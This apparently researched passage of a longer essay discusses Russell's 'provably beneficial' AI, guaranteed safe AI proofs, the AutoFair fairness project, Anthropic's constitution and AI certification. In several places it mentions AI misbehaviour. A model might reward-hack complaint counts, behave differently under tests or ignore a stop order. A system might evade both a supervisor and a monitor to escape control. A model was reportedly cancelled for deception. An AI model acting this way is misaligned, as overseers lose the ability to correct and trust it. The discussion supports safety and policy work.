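| The machine has the right model of people's mistakes | Researchers can test whether it predicts behaviour, but not whether it has correctly identified the mistakes |
| The machine pursues the person's goal and nothing else | Engineers can read a reward function that they wrote, but in a trained network they can only look for signs of other aims |
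| The machine finds a good enough solution | Yes in simulations where the designers know the goal, but much less so outside them |
| Doing nothing is possible and harmless | Often, for a simple device |
| The machine doesn't change what the person wants | Interviews before and after can detect a change, but can't settle which preferences should count |
| The machine affects only one person | Yes, and it is usually false |

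The model of people's mistakes is the hardest to check because of Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility theorem. A machine could predict every cigarette a smoker lights and still be wrong about whether she wants to smoke.

The assumption about doing nothing is easy to overlook. A self-driving car can't safely do nothing in the fast lane of a motorway. People can also come to depend on a machine. Suppose a woman's own management of her finances was worth 10 before she had an assistant, but only 4 after ten years of relying on it. If the assistant now achieves 6, she is 2 better off than she would be without it, but 4 worse off than she was at the start. A machine that planned over her whole life could allow for this if its model included her loss of skill. Russell worries that something similar could happen to humanity as a whole. Even if every technical problem were solved, he writes,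 people might become "lotus eaters", enfeebled by machines that run everything for them. He expects that machines might offer to stand back and let people exert themselves, but that people would choose slightly more helpful designs.

The promise of "provably beneficial" AI has to change when a machine affects several people. In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell replies to an essay about the plurality of human values that this plurality is "far from impossible to handle". His example is a simple utilitarian machine that maximises the sum of everyone's utilities. Such a machine is easy to define once those utilities are on a common scale, but it isn't provably beneficial to each person it affects. If a decision is worth 3 to Ana and −1 to Ben, the machine will make it, and Ben will be worse off. Giving everyone a veto would protect Ben, but it would often leave the machine unable to act.

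### Proving safety instead of benefit

A later proposal asks for a proof that a machine is safe, whether or not it makes anyone better off. Russell is among its supporters. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, define a guaranteed safe system as one that comes with a quantitative guarantee produced from:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world
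- a safety specification, which describes mathematically which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

The system itself can be a neural network that nobody understands, as long as the verifier can establish that its outputs are safe.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone can't provide such a guarantee because testers may miss serious failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, yet users found ways round its safeguards within a day of its release. They also draw an analogy with bridges. About 25 per cent of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better engineering theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade.

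#### How it would work

Household robots are among their examples, with a specification that includes navigating safely around people. Suppose Lena's kitchen robot moves at up to 1 metre per second, takes half a second to stop, and must never be moving when it touches anyone. In the world model, people move at no more than 2 metres per second, in any direction and for any reason. While the robot is stopping, the gap between it and a person can shrink by at most 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 1.5 metres. The robot therefore meets the specification if it starts braking whenever someone comes within 1.5 metres.

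Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that was both highly accurate and easy to interpret, so they suggest specifying a set of things people might do and proving the system safe for all of them. The proof doesn't require a model of what Lena wants or how often she makes mistakes, so it avoids the most troublesome assumption in Russell's theorem. But it only guarantees against injury, so the robot can satisfy its specification while making pancakes for someone who wanted bread. A guarantee of benefit couldn't treat people as unpredictable in this way, because it would depend on what they want.

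The proof is also only as good as the world model. If a child runs in at 3 metres per second, the robot needs a distance of 2 metres. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for such errors. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that they have proved safe over n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With 1,000 steps, this is about 0.37 if ε = 0.001 and about 0.999 if ε = 0.000001. The formula is useful only if someone can justify the value of ε. Attackers have already broken into formally verified computer systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware, so even when a proof about software is correct, its guarantee can fail because of something outside the proof's model.

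#### Is the world too complicated?

Dalrymple and colleagues consider the objection that the world is too complicated to model accurately enough. They reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, which would weaken the guarantee accordingly. They also argue that an AI system could seriously threaten humanity only if it could plan reliably in the real world, which would mean that sufficiently accurate models are possible. They add that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and that theirs at least makes them explicit.

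The last reply is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but the argument about dangerous systems is weaker. A system might have an accurate model of the world inside a network that no person could audit, so people couldn't use that model in a proof they could trust. A system could also cause a disaster with a plan that happened to work once. Stating an assumption clearly gives critics something specific to dispute, but it doesn't make the assumption true.

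#### What should the proof be about?

The specification may be an even bigger obstacle. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the person who receives it. Developers could instead forbid advice the chatbot believes is harmful, but then they would need a reliable way to find out what it believes. If they measure harm by something simpler, such as the number of complaints, a capable system may find ways to reduce complaints without reducing harm.

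Learning the specification from people again raises the problem of inferring preferences from behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues cite Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem and Skalse and Abate's sensitivity results as reasons why learned reward functions aren't yet a reliable source of specifications. They describe assistance games as another possible source. A developer could verify that a machine was "provably beneficial" to the person in such a game, so Russell's promise remains one possible specification within this framework. But the proof would still require assumptions about how the person's behaviour relates to her preferences, which are the hardest part of that promise to justify.

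Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options by how much safety they would provide. On their scale for specifications, level 0 means having no specification. At level 1, human judges evaluate a system by their intuitions and preferences, which is close to what raters do in RLHF. A level 7 specification captures everything people might want in every context. On the scale for verifiers, informal testing is at level 1, and only levels 8 to 10 provide strong guarantees.

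They expected AI to take over much of the specialised work of writing proofs. AI systems have since become far better at producing proofs that a computer can check, so this part of the plan looks more realistic than it did in 2024. People don't need to understand the proofs, because a program of a few hundred lines can check them. But better provers don't settle what should be proved or whether the world model is accurate.

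The proposal is most convincing for narrow tasks. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest building DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens, and translating software into a safer programming language with a proof that the new program behaves like the old one. They also suggest AI hardware with a remotely operated kill switch, which resembles the small, verifiable shutdown module that Carey wanted.

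### A guarantee of fairness

An EU research project used nearly the same words for a different aim. AutoFair, in full "Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence with Guarantees", ran from October 2022 to September 2025 with a budget of about €3.84 million. According to its interim report of the same name on CORDIS, the EU's research database, the project's partners included Workable, a hiring platform, and Dateio, which uses card data to send cash-back offers to banks' customers. The project description on CORDIS lists studies of recruitment, gender inequality in advertising and discrimination against bank clients.

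The "guarantees" concern unfair bias. A developer can limit some measure of bias during training, so that the resulting system can't exceed the limit, or leave an existing system unchanged and show people its trade-offs. AutoFair looked for an approach between these two. A hiring system is usually a chain of steps that clean the data, train a model, score the applicants and turn the scores into a shortlist. The researchers wanted to certify steps separately and combine them in a way that guaranteed the whole chain. They also planned to replace steps with fairer versions that use some randomness. For example, a program that always listed the same one of two equally good candidates first could choose the order at random.

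Certifying that a system is fair requires choosing between measures of fairness that can conflict. Suppose 100 people from each of two districts apply for 70 jobs, and 50 applicants from the first district and 20 from the second are qualified. A system that picks exactly the qualified applicants gives equally qualified people the same result wherever they live, but it accepts 50 per cent of applicants from the first district and 20 per cent from the second. To accept 35 per cent from each, it would have to reject 15 qualified people from the first district and accept 15 unqualified people from the second.

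AutoFair's approach was to calculate such trade-offs and show them to people. Its planned outputs on CORDIS include pictures of the Pareto front, the set of options where improving one measure would make another worse. In 2025, the project published a technical paper on calculating this front efficiently for fairness and performance. Another of its papers, *Fairness Aware Counterfactuals for Subgroups*, uses explanations of what would have to change for a decision to come out differently. If rejected applicants from one district typically needed one more year of experience and similar applicants from another needed three, comparing the explanations would reveal a difference that individual explanations might not.

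This is a long way from Russell's meaning of "human-compatible". When AutoFair's developers limit a chosen measure of bias, they supply a fixed requirement, much as in the standard model. Uncertainty about objectives returns only when the system learns which fairness measures its users prefer. Even then, if the system learns from the employer, it may satisfy the employer's idea of fairness while the rejected applicants, whom the decision affects more, have no say. The project planned working groups that would include businesses, public authorities and non-profit organisations, which could partly make up for this.

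AutoFair's narrower promise has the advantage of being checkable. An auditor can count how many applicants a system accepts from each district, but no similar count exists for how well a machine serves a person's preferences over complete futures. The auditor still needs suitable data, and a certificate based on last year's applicants may not hold for next year's.

By March 2024, the project had produced seven journal papers and 13 conference papers. It also planned open-source tools for explanation and for choosing between fairness measures. The interim report gives no figures on whether the project's methods made hiring or bank offers fairer, which would matter more to its industrial partners.

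Some of the project's research comes closer to Russell's concerns. A 2025 paper in its list studies when models that learn preferences from comparisons are monotonic, meaning roughly that telling the model you prefer an option can't lower that option's score. This is a modest guarantee, but any machine that learns what people want from their choices ought to have it.

### Training a model to accept oversight

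Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, tries to get similar deference from its models without a proof. In January 2026, it published a new constitution for Claude, which it uses in training. The constitution explains why Claude should act in certain ways and keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. It says that when Claude's aims conflict, Claude should generally put safety first, which includes not undermining appropriate human oversight during this phase of AI development. Anthropic set this priority because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values.

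Russell also bases deference on the possibility of error, but specifically error about what the human wants. In the off-switch game, Clara's assistant is unsure of her preferences and infers that her veto is informative. The constitution bases deference on possible errors in the model itself, including ones the model can't detect. Carey's machine, for example, disregarded an order to stop because its reward function had a reversed sign. A model that had really learned to prioritize oversight would stop despite that error.

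Such a model would still ask Clara even when she was wrong so often that the off-switch calculation favoured acting alone. In this respect, the constitution resembles Benavoli and colleagues' rule that gives shutdown instructions absolute priority, though the word "generally" leaves more room for judgement.

However, if training gives a model the wrong values, a failure the constitution is meant to guard against, the model's commitment to oversight may be flawed too. It might repeat the reasons for accepting oversight without acting on them when it matters. Russell's theorem at least specifies conditions under which an AI will defer to humans, even if nobody can check them all. With a trained model, developers have to measure its behavior and look for signs of its motives, and the model may behave differently in situations that look like tests.

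In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that developers must slow the growth of AI's capabilities so that risk prevention has time to keep up. The essay links to the company's constitution as part of its work on AI risks, but doesn't present training as sufficient. Russell disagreed with the proposal, and by then he was asking for a different kind of assurance from the one he had hoped for in 2017.

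### From "value alignment" to certification

Russell traces much of his approach to 2014. *AI and Uncertainty* describes him on the Paris Metro that winter, listening to Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei* on his way to a choir rehearsal. He thought that AI should support moments like this one. He also thought that designers should build systems that work with people towards their complex and shifting goals, instead of giving a machine an objective and stepping back. He says he first used the term "value alignment" for the problem that same year.

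His 2017 slides use "value alignment" as the heading for inverse reinforcement learning and "provably beneficial" for the kind of system the whole field should aim for. In the 2022 essay, he uses "provably beneficial" throughout and hardly mentions alignment. He also admits that a good design isn't enough, because somebody might deliberately leave out the safeguards. He compares this to malware and says our record in dealing with it gives no grounds for optimism. He hoped that researchers would first agree on designs, which would give policymakers something concrete to regulate.

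By September 2023, he was much more impatient. *Spies, scientists, defense officials, and tech founders can't agree* (Taylor, 2023) reports his complaint that technology companies had obstructed regulation for so long that officials were "running around like headless chickens". The next year, he and his co-authors on guaranteed safe AI wrote that, above certain levels of risk or capability, developers should have to demonstrate that their systems are safe. "Provably beneficial" had been a goal for researchers in 2017, but under this proposal a company would have to provide evidence of safety before releasing a product.

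#### Regretting the word

In autumn 2026, OpenAI cancelled a model planned for release as GPT-6.1 Astra because tests showed it was deceptive and misaligned in other ways. "I think it's about time," Russell said in an interview for The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. A Ukrainian summary of the interview, InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), adds that he regretted introducing the term "value alignment". He thought the term had led people to believe that the only solution was a machine that knew exactly what they wanted, which he considered unattainable. He also rejected the idea that developers could align a system once and then leave it running.

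This agrees with what he had said all along, though it may sound like a retreat. His machines were supposed to remain uncertain about people's preferences and keep learning, so perfect alignment was never their starting point. He regrets using a word that suggests a finished state. His critics can still reasonably say that "provably beneficial" raised similar expectations, since most people who hear it won't think of technical conditions such as a prior with the right support.

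#### What a certificate would have to show

Russell now wants governments to certify AI systems before release, as they do aircraft. InternetUA's *Не сповільнювати, а сертифікувати* (2026) summarises his reply to Amodei in *The Guardian*. Amodei had compared his plan to the safety car in Formula 1, which slows the drivers without stopping the race. Russell objected that safety requirements shouldn't depend on how much time a slowdown provides. If an aircraft needs more than a year to pass its tests, its manufacturer has to wait. He saw some common ground, because Amodei also wrote that models reaching a certain level of capability should need certificates.

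Russell thinks the risk of losing control of superintelligent systems should be about one in 100 million per year. He contrasts this with estimates of one in ten or one in five that he attributes to some heads of AI companies. His figure sets a precise safety requirement, but testing alone couldn't show that a system met it. If failures occur at random and testers see none, they need about 3/r years of testing to be 95 per cent confident that the yearly rate is below r. For one in 100 million, that is 300 million years, or a million copies of the system running for 300 years. The copies would share flaws, so they wouldn't count as independent tests.

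Engineers can reach very low failure rates by combining safeguards. As Dalrymple and colleagues explain, if two components each fail with probability 1/n and their failures are independent, both fail with probability 1/n². Two safeguards that each fail once in 10,000 years would therefore meet Russell's standard. But independence is much harder to justify for AI than for most aircraft parts. The same convincing explanation might mislead both a human supervisor and an automated monitor, and a system trying to escape control could look for a way past both at once.

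A certificate would therefore have to rely on a model of the system and its surroundings as well as on tests, and the model's assumptions would be as hard to check as those behind Russell's theorem. For the most capable general-purpose systems, no available method comes close to showing that the risk is as low as one in 100 million. A government that applied his standard strictly would have to keep those systems off the market until a method could show this. Russell accepts this consequence and argues that humanity has the right to stop a technology that becomes unacceptably dangerous, even if investors have already put trillions of dollars into it.
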